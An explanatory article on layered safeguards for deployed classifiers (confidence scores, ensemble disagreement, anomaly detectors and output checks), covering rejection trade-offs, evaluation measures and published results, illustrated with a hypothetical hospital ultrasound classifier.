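# Ensembles, anomaly detectors and output checks as layered safeguards for deployed classifiers

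## What the layers are and what happens when one objects

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a medical scan to a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples, and even good ones make mistakes. Where mistakes have serious consequences, engineers can add further checks, or *layers*, to the deployed model (the *main classifier*). Any layer can object to a prediction. An objection leads to *rejection*, in which the system withholds the prediction and passes the case to a fallback, such as a person or a safe default.

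There are three broad kinds of layer: other models whose predictions may differ from the main classifier's, scores that may flag an input as unusual, and rules that the output may break. How much each layer adds depends on how well the main classifier's own output already separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which it does better than one might expect.

### From an input to an answer

Take an imaginary hospital whose classifier sorts abdominal ultrasound scans into three classes: no finding, gallstones and liver mass. The network turns the pixels of a scan into a few hundred internal features, and its final step turns those features into one raw score per class. These raw scores, or *logits*, can have any size and either sign. The softmax function converts them into class probabilities:

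pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a scan gets logits of 4 for gallstones, 2 for no finding and 1 for liver mass. The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier outputs "gallstones".

The probabilities always add up to 100%, so some class ranks highest whatever the input. If a nurse uploads a knee scan by mistake, the network still divides 100% among no finding, gallstones and liver mass, because those are its only classes. The exponential function also grows so fast that modest differences between logits turn into near-certainty. Doubling the three logits above raises the probability of gallstones from 84% to 98%.

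Google PAIR's interactive article *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* describes a digit classifier that labels a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier, when given random noise, assigned its top digit an average probability of 91%.

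### The confidence score

Even so, the class probabilities can provide a useful warning. A *confidence score* is a number that the system computes from the main classifier's own output. It is usually the highest class probability, but it can also be the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable, so high entropy means low confidence. For the gallstone scan it is 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The choice between the two scores hardly matters in practice. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) computed both for 10,000 images and found that they ranked the images in almost the same order.

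Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier's highest probability can't be read literally as its chance of being right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong predictions had an average probability of 80%. But wrong predictions still tended, quite reliably, to have lower probabilities than correct ones. They measured this tendency with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked correct prediction scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. The highest probability had an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on a harder set with a hundred classes and 82% on the sentiment of film reviews.

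This has held up as the baseline for ten years. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared it with eighteen other published scores on photographs that differ from the training data, including corrupted images and artistic renditions. On the three networks for which they tabulate every method, only one of the eighteen ever beat it on average AUROC, by 0.0002. Their own method, which adds a second signal from inside the network, raised the AUROC on those networks by 0.001 to 0.009.

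A second signal could help because the confidence score leaves out most of the information in a network's features. One of their networks describes each image with 768 features, and the score reduces these to one number. Around any image, the features can shift slightly in 767 independent directions with practically no effect on the score. However, much of what varies in those directions turns out to be useless for finding errors, and adding a badly chosen signal makes detection worse. When Gogulapati combined the highest probability and the entropy with a simple measure of distance from typical features, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. That was one training run with a deliberately crude distance, so it isn't evidence against distances in general. But the confidence score takes almost no extra computation, so an added layer is worthwhile only if it improves on that score.

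### Where wrong predictions come from

Some inputs are hard to classify even though they are similar to the training data. A small gallstone and a polyp can look alike on ultrasound, and if the image does not show the difference, more training data will not help. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, use the term *ambiguity rejection* for declining to classify such inputs. They also include cases where the chosen type of model is too simple to capture the true relation between input and class, which more data will not fix either.

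Other inputs belong to a class missing from the list. For example, none of the hospital's three classes is correct for a scan that shows an aneurysm. Such a scan is one kind of *out-of-distribution input*, an input from a different source or population than the training data.

The scans can also drift gradually away from the network's training data, for example because the hospital replaces its scanners or begins to treat more children. A damaged probe can cause the same problem in an afternoon. Someone may also alter a scan on purpose so that the classifier gives the answer they want. Hendrickx and colleagues group unknown situations, drift, broken sensors and deliberately misleading examples under *novelty rejection*. This grouping makes sense if the only question is whether an input resembles the training data. It is too broad for someone who builds safeguards, because an attacker, unlike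 a drifting scanner, may adapt to the safeguard.

The survey also says that an ordinary classifier supports only ambiguity rejection, because it models how classes depend on inputs and contains no information about which inputs are common. This looks too strict as a description of experimental results. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier was not trained on photographs of landscapes and rooms, yet its highest probability still distinguished them from its usual images with an AUROC of 95%. But the signal is erratic, and an input can differ enough from the training data to cause errors while the probabilities stay high. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

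A confidence score is even less reliable under deliberate manipulation, because an attacker who raises the logit of the wrong class also raises the highest probability.

### Three kinds of layer

The first kind of layer relies on *ensemble disagreement*, meaning how far several models' predictions differ on the same input. The hospital could train five networks on the same scans and compare their answers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) made this a standard technique. Its method starts each network from different random settings, shuffles the training data differently for each, and averages the resulting class probabilities. Training doesn't determine what a network should output on inputs far from its training data, so, as Google PAIR explains, the networks give overconfident but different answers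 there, and the average is less confident than its members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The more networks they averaged, the more evenly the probabilities spread over the ten digits. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

An *anomaly score* measures how much an input differs from the training data, regardless of what the main classifier predicts. For the knee scan, it might be the distance between its features and those of the most similar scans in the training set. Hendrickx and colleagues note that running this check as a separate filter in front of the classifier is convenient because it works with any model, requires no retraining, and makes it clear why the system turned a case away. But the filter has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so it will stop unusual scans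 that the classifier would have handled well and let through the familiar-looking stone that might be a polyp.

An *output check* tests the prediction against a rule, the context or an independent source of evidence. If the classifier reports gallstones and the patient's record shows that she no longer has a gallbladder, something is wrong, even if the probability is high and the scan looks ordinary. An output check can use information that is not in the image, which ensembles and anomaly detectors cannot. It is also narrow, since a report of "no finding" in a patient who does have gallstones breaks no rule.

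### What rejection buys and what it costs

When any of these layers rejects a prediction, it withholds the prediction without correcting it, so the rest of the system has to handle a missing output instead of a possibly wrong one. Hospital staff can see that a diagnosis is missing and deal with it, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one and gets passed on. This idea is older than machine learning. Safety engineers have long paired a component with a detector that forces a safe stop when the component may not be working properly, and they build redundant components in the hope that these will not all fail at once. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) applies the same reasoning to classifiers with a monitor called SPROUT.

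Their accounting has four cells: a prediction is correct or wrong, and the layers pass it or reject it. Gogulapati's experiment supplies real numbers. His classifier labelled 10,000 test images and got 708 wrong. Rejecting the 1,000 images with the lowest highest-class probability gives this:

| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8,717 | 283 | 9,000 |
| Rejected | 575 | 425 | 1,000 |
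| All | 9,292 | 708 | 10,000 |

The *residual error rate* is the share of all inputs on which the layer accepts a wrong prediction, 283 out of 10,000, or 2.8%, down from 7.1% without the layer. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong predictions that the layer accepts, 283 out of 708, or 40%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct predictions that the layer rejects, 575 out of 9,292, or 6.2%.

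Although that last figure is small, correct predictions are so numerous that they make up more than half of the rejections. If the rejected images were scans, a radiologist would read 1,000 of them and find that the classifier had labelled 575 correctly. Accuracy is also ambiguous once a system can reject predictions. Accuracy among the passed predictions, which a vendor is likely to quote, rose from 92.9% to 96.9%, while the share of all images that received a correct automatic answer fell to 87.2%.

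At best, a layer rejects every wrong prediction and nothing else, so removing all of a poor classifier's errors always means many rejections. SPROUT came close to this limit in one test, where 22.63% of a classifier's answers were wrong and SPROUT removed all of these errors by withholding 22.64% of the answers.

Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then derived the optimal rule for rejecting cases and the general relation between the error and rejection rates. In the rule's simplest form, a correct answer carries a penalty of 0, a wrong one 1 and a rejection c. If the most probable class has probability p, passing the prediction carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should reject whenever 1 − p is greater than c, that is,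 whenever p is below 1 − c. If a wrong report does the hospital as much harm as twenty extra readings by a radiologist, then c is 0.05 and every prediction below 95% goes to the radiologist. With only two classes, rejection is never worthwhile if c is 0.5 or more, because the more probable class is wrong at most half the time.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier combined with a function that assigns a confidence score. The model abstains when the score falls below a threshold.

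But Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and softmax probabilities generally are not. On 1,000 images that Gogulapati held back from training, the highest probability for each image averaged 98.1%, but accuracy was 92.4%. When probabilities are inflated like this, a 95% cutoff accepts predictions that are much less than 95% likely to be correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. The alternative is to stop treating the score as a probability, try different cutoffs on labelled cases and count what each one lets through.

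On Gogulapati's test images, the number of errors removed per rejection fell quickly as the cutoff rose. The first 1,000 rejections removed 425 errors, the second 1,000 removed 185 and the third 55. The next 2,000 together removed only 35. By then half of all the images had gone to the fallback, 4,300 of them with correct predictions, and eight errors still got through. A stricter cutoff could catch those eight only by rejecting still more correct predictions. A layer that uses something other than the class probabilities might catch them while rejecting fewer correct predictions, as long as it does not fail on the same eight images.

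## Deciding what the layers must catch and how to score them

Whoever deploys a classifier wants to stop wrong predictions, and many of these occur on ordinary inputs. Much of the research on safeguards is instead about detecting unusual inputs, on the reasoning that a classifier should do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, and 1,000 of them belong to classes missing from its list. It gets all 1,000 wrong, along with 3% of the other 99,000 (2,970 inputs), for a total of 3,970 errors. A perfect novelty detector, which rejects every input of an unknown class and nothing else, would remove 1,000 of these errors, or about a quarter. The error rate across all 100,000 inputs would fall only from 3.97% to 2.97%.

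The result depends heavily on the share of inputs that come from unknown classes. With 10,000 such inputs instead of 1,000, the same detector would remove 79% of the errors. At this classifier's 3% error rate, unknown classes cause more than half of all errors only when they make up more than about 2.9% of the inputs.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, not by the unusual inputs they flag. In one example, a network classifies 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 80.4% when they are brightened by a factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A detector that rejected every photograph at factor 2 would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one. It is unclear at which factor the photographs become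 out-of-distribution inputs, but it is easy to determine whether a prediction is wrong on labelled data.

Their experiment paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual inputs: three with unknown classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with deliberate attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 conditions. They first simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, using the known labels. Even on the sets with unknown classes, it caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median condition. It did worse on the altered images and the attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

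A figure near 93% may not be comparable with the quarter in the example above, because benchmarks can contain far more novel inputs than a working system receives. If a test set has 10,000 familiar images with a 5% error rate and 10,000 images of unknown classes, the unknown classes account for 10,000 of the 10,500 errors. A perfect novelty detector would then catch about 95% of the errors, largely because of the mix of images in the test set.

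Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Four used the logits: the highest class probability, a score called Energy, and a version of each that first clips unusually large activations in the network (ReAct). The other two used the network's internal features. One measured the distance from typical training features, and the other, Outside-the-Box, drew boxes around the training features and rejected anything outside them. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead when the task was to find unusual inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer when the monitors were scored on errors. A team that chose its monitor from published results on detecting unusual inputs could therefore choose a poor one for catching errors.

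The same reasoning led to a simple improvement, which was to leave misclassified training images out when fitting Outside-the-Box. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and these stretched the boxes because their features lay far from those of the rest of their class. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while 68% of rejections were still justified.

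### Three measures and the decisions they inform

AUROC, which the previous section used for wrong predictions, can also measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unusual ones. The two figures can differ a lot for the same score, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. AUROC is useful for comparing scores on a fixed classifier before anyone has picked a cutoff. It doesn't show how many false alarms a particular cutoff produces, and it can mislead when the classifiers differ. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method which makes the classifier worse may raise the AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

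The false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@95, measures a layer's performance at a single cutoff. In the studies below, the "positives" are the inputs that should pass. The cutoff lets through 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of bad inputs that also get through. If the positives are correct predictions, this is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (If a paper treats the bad inputs as the positives, FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at which a layer catches 95% of them.) FPR@95 helps to decide whether a layer is worth the extra work it sends to the fallback. In the example with 100,000 inputs, 5% of the correct predictions is about 4,800 cases for someone to review.

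A risk-coverage curve shows what happens at every cutoff. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers automatically, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Gogulapati's experiment from the previous section gives these points:

| Coverage | Wrong predictions passed | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% |

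This is the most useful of the three for deciding how much work to automate. An operator who can tolerate a 1% error rate among automatic answers would have to send between 20% and 30% of these images to the fallback.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the area under this curve (AURC), the average risk over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, avoid AURC because a more accurate classifier has a lower curve even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. Both positions make sense, because AURC is useful for choosing between complete systems, and AUROC for comparing confidence scores on a classifier that is already in place.

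AUROC and AURC ranked ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout differently when Jaeger and colleagues compared them. ConfidNet is a small extra network that estimates the probability the main classifier gives to the true class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower on both datasets (0.0052 against 0.0053 on CIFAR-10, and 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100).

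None of these measures depends on whether predictions given a probability of 95% are correct 95% of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that ranked their predictions identically, one with accurate probabilities and one with greatly inflated ones. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, yet both had an AUROC of 0.82. Correcting inflated probabilities makes a rule like Chow's usable, but it helps find errors only if it changes the order of the scores.

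### When unfamiliar inputs are mixed in

A deployed classifier receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one stream. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) therefore divides inputs into three groups: familiar inputs that the classifier gets right, familiar inputs that it gets wrong, and inputs of unknown classes. Novelty detection benchmarks measure how well a score separates the last group from the other two, so they penalise it for flagging any familiar input, even one that the classifier gets wrong. A safeguard should separate correct predictions from everything else, and it need not distinguish between the two groups it should reject.

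Because of this difference, some scores do well on novelty benchmarks but badly as safeguards. In one of their tests, energy, the logarithm of Σ exp(zₖ) over the logits, beat the highest probability at novelty detection but was no better at separating unknown classes from correct predictions. Its advantage came from giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which a safeguard should not do.

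Xia and Bouganis trained networks on 200 classes of photographs and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, from closely related objects to random noise. The table gives FPR@95 for one type of network, averaged over five training runs. The last column applies these rates to the earlier example with 2,970 errors on familiar inputs and 1,000 inputs of unknown classes. That column is only illustrative, because their network misclassified 19% of familiar images and a better classifier could have different rates.

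| Score | Familiar errors passed | Unknown classes passed | Errors passed, of 3,970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 52% | 43% | about 1,980 |
| Energy | 70% | 35% | about 2,430 |
| ViM | 78% | 38% | about 2,700 |
| SIRC | 52% | 35% | about 1,900 |

Even the plain confidence score leaves fewer errors than the 2,970 left by the perfect novelty detector, but it raises about 4,800 false alarms, compared with none for the perfect detector.

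ViM combines Energy with a measure of how far an image's features stray from the main directions of the training data. Its results vary widely with the type of image. It passed only 0.3% of the noise images, compared with 57% for the highest probability. But it passed 57% of the plant and animal photographs from the iNaturalist collection, compared with 33% for the highest probability.

SIRC is Xia and Bouganis's own method. It starts from a confidence score S₁, such as the highest probability, and adjusts it with a feature-based score S₂ that tends to be low for unfamiliar inputs:

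C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first bracket is how far the confidence falls short of its maximum, and the second multiplies this shortfall. They set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar inputs, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average S₂, the multiplier is 1.05, so the result is almost the same as using confidence alone. At three standard deviations below the average, the multiplier is 2, and at five it is 8.4. An input with odd features therefore needs much higher confidence to pass. If S₂ is useless for some type of unfamiliar input, the score falls back on S₁ and does little worse than S₁ would alone.

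### How often elaborate scores beat the plain one

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to evaluate scores from several research fields on the errors of actual classifiers. It uses six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Twelve of its tests involve only known classes, either in ordinary test images or in images with corruptions or unfamiliar subtypes, such as a new breed of a known animal. Another eleven add classes absent from the classifier's training data. They found that no published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

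The separate results show where the elaborate scores fail. With a vision transformer, a modern type of image network, the Mahalanobis distance (a distance from typical features that allows for how the features vary together) had a worse AURC than the highest probability in all twelve tests with known classes, but a better one in at least seven of the eleven tests with new classes. ConfidNet, tested on convolutional networks, an older type, beat the highest probability in five of the twelve tests with known classes.

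Monte Carlo dropout did much better on the convolutional networks, with a lower AURC than a single run in eleven of the twelve tests. Jaeger and colleagues count it among the softmax baselines, but it takes fifty runs per image. With the vision transformer, it could also do serious harm, raising the average risk on the shifted tissue slides from 6% to 30%.

They also found that ordinary rounding can greatly lower the baseline's score. When a network is very confident, the computer may round many different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the highest probability was 95% with 64-bit numbers, 86% with the usual 32 bits and 69% with 16 bits. This may partly explain why some published methods beat the baseline. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax fixes the problem.

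Bernhardt and colleagues tested only how well nine scores detect errors on medical images similar to the training data. Their six collections included chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None consistently beat the baseline score, the highest class probability. Ensembles made classification more accurate, but they did not reliably make the remaining errors easier to find. TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It did well on some collections but clearly worse than the baseline on two, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features.

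Even so, the baseline may not be good enough for a hospital. Its AUROC was above 75% on every collection, well above chance. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 20%, every score they tried still missed a very large share of the errors on most collections.

Shin and Kim's 2026 comparison, described in the previous section, supports the same conclusion. Together these studies are strong evidence for starting with the highest probability as the score. They cover only image classifiers, and mostly scores computed from the main classifier itself, so they have little bearing on output checks that use independent evidence.

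### Are the methods answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise unknown ones, whichever score is computed from it. Such a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn others. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

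One test of how much information the features lacked was to train a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on hard collections. With features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its error was still over 5%, and by this test no score based on those features could do better. Scores based on the logits also did poorly. At the cutoff that kept 95% of the familiar images, they accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

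Li and colleagues also show that the usual remedies have drawbacks or help only in narrow cases. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images, improved the detection of most unknown classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which the classifier should have handled. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to that class's training examples. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", correctly set aside bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice, which were more like its known classes.

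How far this critique applies to a safeguard depends on the safeguard's purpose. Li and colleagues object that logit-based scores measure uncertainty about the label and so confuse ambiguous familiar images with unfamiliar ones. For example, such scores were poor at distinguishing photographs containing several objects from photographs of unknown classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. This is a serious flaw in a novelty detector but matters much less in an error detector, because a classifier is likely to get ambiguous photographs wrong, and rejecting them is often right.

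One of their language experiments also looks less alarming if a safeguard's job is to catch wrong predictions. They trained a model to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its uncertainty scores failed to flag over 95% of the examples from a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of the unflagged examples correctly, and a safeguard should let correct predictions through.

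Their point about confident mistakes on unknown classes still holds under this change of aim, since every such prediction is wrong. There is also good reason to keep novelty detection, because sometimes the unknown class is itself the hazard. If the imaginary hospital's classifier labels a scan of an aneurysm "no finding", the consequences may be far worse than if it confuses a gallstone with a polyp, but a count that treats all errors equally doesn't show the difference.

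Xia and Bouganis allow for this by giving errors on familiar inputs a weight of β and accepted inputs of unknown classes a weight of 1 − β. With the rates in the table above, Energy becomes as good as the highest probability once an accepted unknown-class input is weighted about 6.6 times as heavily as an ordinary error, which corresponds to a β of about 0.13. SIRC is still slightly better than Energy there because it passes fewer errors of both types. A dangerous unknown class is therefore a good reason to add an anomaly score while keeping the confidence score. If the hospital can name the hazard in advance, it can also collect examples and train on them as an extra class, which Li and colleagues found works when the examples resemble what later arrives.

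### Weighing errors by the harm they do

Errors on known classes also differ in how much harm they cause. For a car that reads road signs, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the whole system in which the model operates. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

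They tried this on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector, an emergency brake and a monitor that stopped the car when the camera image or the detections looked implausible. Over 53 simulated drives with various image faults, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the frames with detection errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of all frames. Those results are decent by the usual standards, but on the same drives the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. Driving time fell that much mainly because each simulated drive ended as soon as the brake engaged, so one early false alarm eliminated the rest of the drive.

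A false alarm can also cause harm directly. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor rechecked the candidates for roads and buildings. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when it was scored on each candidate separately, with no penalty for rejecting safe ones, but about a third when it was scored on where the drone came down. Sometimes the monitor rejected a safe site when there was no other, and the drone then stopped its motors and opened a parachute over whatever was below.

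## Using disagreement between models

A confidence score gives no protection when the main classifier is confident and wrong, but a second network may disagree, which serves as a warning. Ensembles are the usual way to get this warning. They also improve the classifier's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of their benefit comes from the disagreement.

### How to build an ensemble

The members of a good ensemble are individually accurate but make different mistakes. In the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, random starting weights and shuffled data provide enough variety, because training can settle on many solutions that fit the data about equally well.

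Older methods often train each member on its own sample of the data. Bagging draws each sample at random with replacement until it is as large as the original set. With N examples, a given example appears in a sample at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 63% when N is large. Each network therefore learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

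Ensemble members can also have different architectures or training sets. This should make shared mistakes less likely, but it requires developing and maintaining several models instead of one.

Small ensembles bring most of the benefit of larger ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five. Adding five more lowered it only to 18.7%.

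### Replacing the main classifier or checking it

The imaginary hospital could replace its ultrasound classifier with an ensemble. The system would average the members' probabilities and output the top class, or reject the case if the average is too uncertain. Alternatively, the hospital could keep its classifier and train a separate model to check it. Doctors would never see the checker's answer, but the system would reject a prediction whenever the checker gives a different class. This works even if the hospital bought the classifier from a vendor and can't modify it. The section on running the layers describes a similar monitor that Stanford researchers built for a brain-bleed detector.

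An ensemble that replaces the classifier corrects some errors, whereas a checker can only reject the wrong predictions. This is one reason Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, prefer ensembles to a separate rejector. They also argue that a separate rejector often makes worse decisions because it shares no information with the classifier. However, by a separate rejector they mean an anomaly detector that screens inputs, so this argument may apply less to a checker that performs the same task as the classifier.

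A checker's value depends on its accuracy and on how many errors it shares with the main classifier. Suppose each gets 500 of 10,000 scans wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 200 scans, and their other errors fall on different scans. They then disagree on 600 scans, and the classifier is wrong on 300 of them. Rejecting all 600 gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. A less accurate checker with 1,000 errors, including the same 200, would catch the same 300 classifier errors but raise 800 false alarms instead of 300. The overlap in this example is invented, and a later section covers measurements on real models.

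### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of members whose top class is the ensemble's answer. If four of five networks choose gallstones, the vote share is 80%. This is easy to explain to a radiologist, but it is coarse. With five members and three classes, the winning share can take only four values, and a member that is 51% confident counts the same as one that is 99% confident.

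The other two measures use the members' full probabilities. If member m assigns the probabilities pₘ and there are M members, the average prediction is p̄ = (1/M) Σ pₘ. Its entropy, H(p̄), measures the ensemble's total uncertainty. Mutual information then subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual members:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The mutual information I is zero when all members give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. The name comes from information theory, where I is the information about the predicted class gained by learning which member made the prediction. With base-2 logarithms, both quantities are in bits, and neither can exceed 1 bit when there are two classes.

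The table shows the three measures for an ensemble of four networks that classify inputs as "gallstones" or "no finding". Thuy and Benoit use the first three patterns to explain the measures.

| Members' probabilities for gallstones | Vote share | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | tied | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, patient has none | 100% | 0 | 0 |
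| 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 75% | 0.88 bits | 0.41 bits |

When all four members give each class a 50% probability, they agree completely. The scan may be ambiguous, and an answer would be wrong about half the time, but a layer that rejected scans only for high mutual information would accept it. Total uncertainty is therefore the safer basis for rejection, and Thuy and Benoit use it.

Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to do next, because more training data may resolve a disagreement between confident members but can't resolve an ambiguous scan. Some systems use simpler measures of spread. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which covers a classifier for astronomical images, uses the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

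No calculation on the members' outputs can detect an error when all four are certain of the same wrong class, because the outputs would be the same if that class were right. Such errors can arise when the members learned from the same wrong labels, or when an unknown class closely resembles a known one, as the letter "I" resembles a 1. An attacker can also try to cause them, as the section on deliberate attack explains.

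### What ensembles add when the data shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles of ten networks on inputs that differed from the training data. For images, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog, each at five strengths. They compared the ensembles with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data to make the probabilities match accuracy better.

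The table gives the median over all the distorted test sets. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the classes. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, gap | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
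| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Ensembles had the best Brier score on both collections, and most of the gain came from the first five members. They also did best on newsgroup posts and, except under very heavy distortion, on predicting ad clicks.

Calibration doesn't affect how a score ranks predictions, but it matters for a safeguard because an operator sets the cutoff before the data drift. If the probabilities then become more inflated, more wrong predictions will pass the cutoff. On the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the calibration gap was at least 0.288 for a single network, 0.180 after temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. An ensemble's cutoff would therefore remain more reliable, but the operator would still need to check it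 after a change of scanner.

Ensembles also did best in a harder test on DNA sequences, where a classifier trained on ten classes of bacteria was given sequences from those classes and from sixty it had not seen. But even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it gave its prediction a probability of 90% or more.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement is the reason for these gains. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the variance between members and the members' average uncertainty, similar to the way entropy is split to calculate mutual information. As expected, variance was higher on shifted photographs than on familiar ones. But among photographs with equal average uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same for both groups.

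The ensemble members disagreed more on shifted data because each had become less certain, and a single network's probabilities already contain much of that signal. This weakens the case for using disagreement as extra evidence and makes it risky to treat high disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The comparison does not show whether, among equally uncertain predictions, those with more disagreement are more often wrong, which is what designers of a safeguard need to know.

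The Brier score of an ensemble's averaged prediction is lower than its members' mean Brier score by exactly the variance between their predictions. When the four networks in the table above split two against two, the two correct networks each score 0 and the two wrong ones each score 2, so the mean is 1. Their averaged prediction of 50% for each class scores 0.5. The variance, added over the two classes, is also 0.5. Disagreement on an input therefore measures how much averaging can be expected to help on that input.

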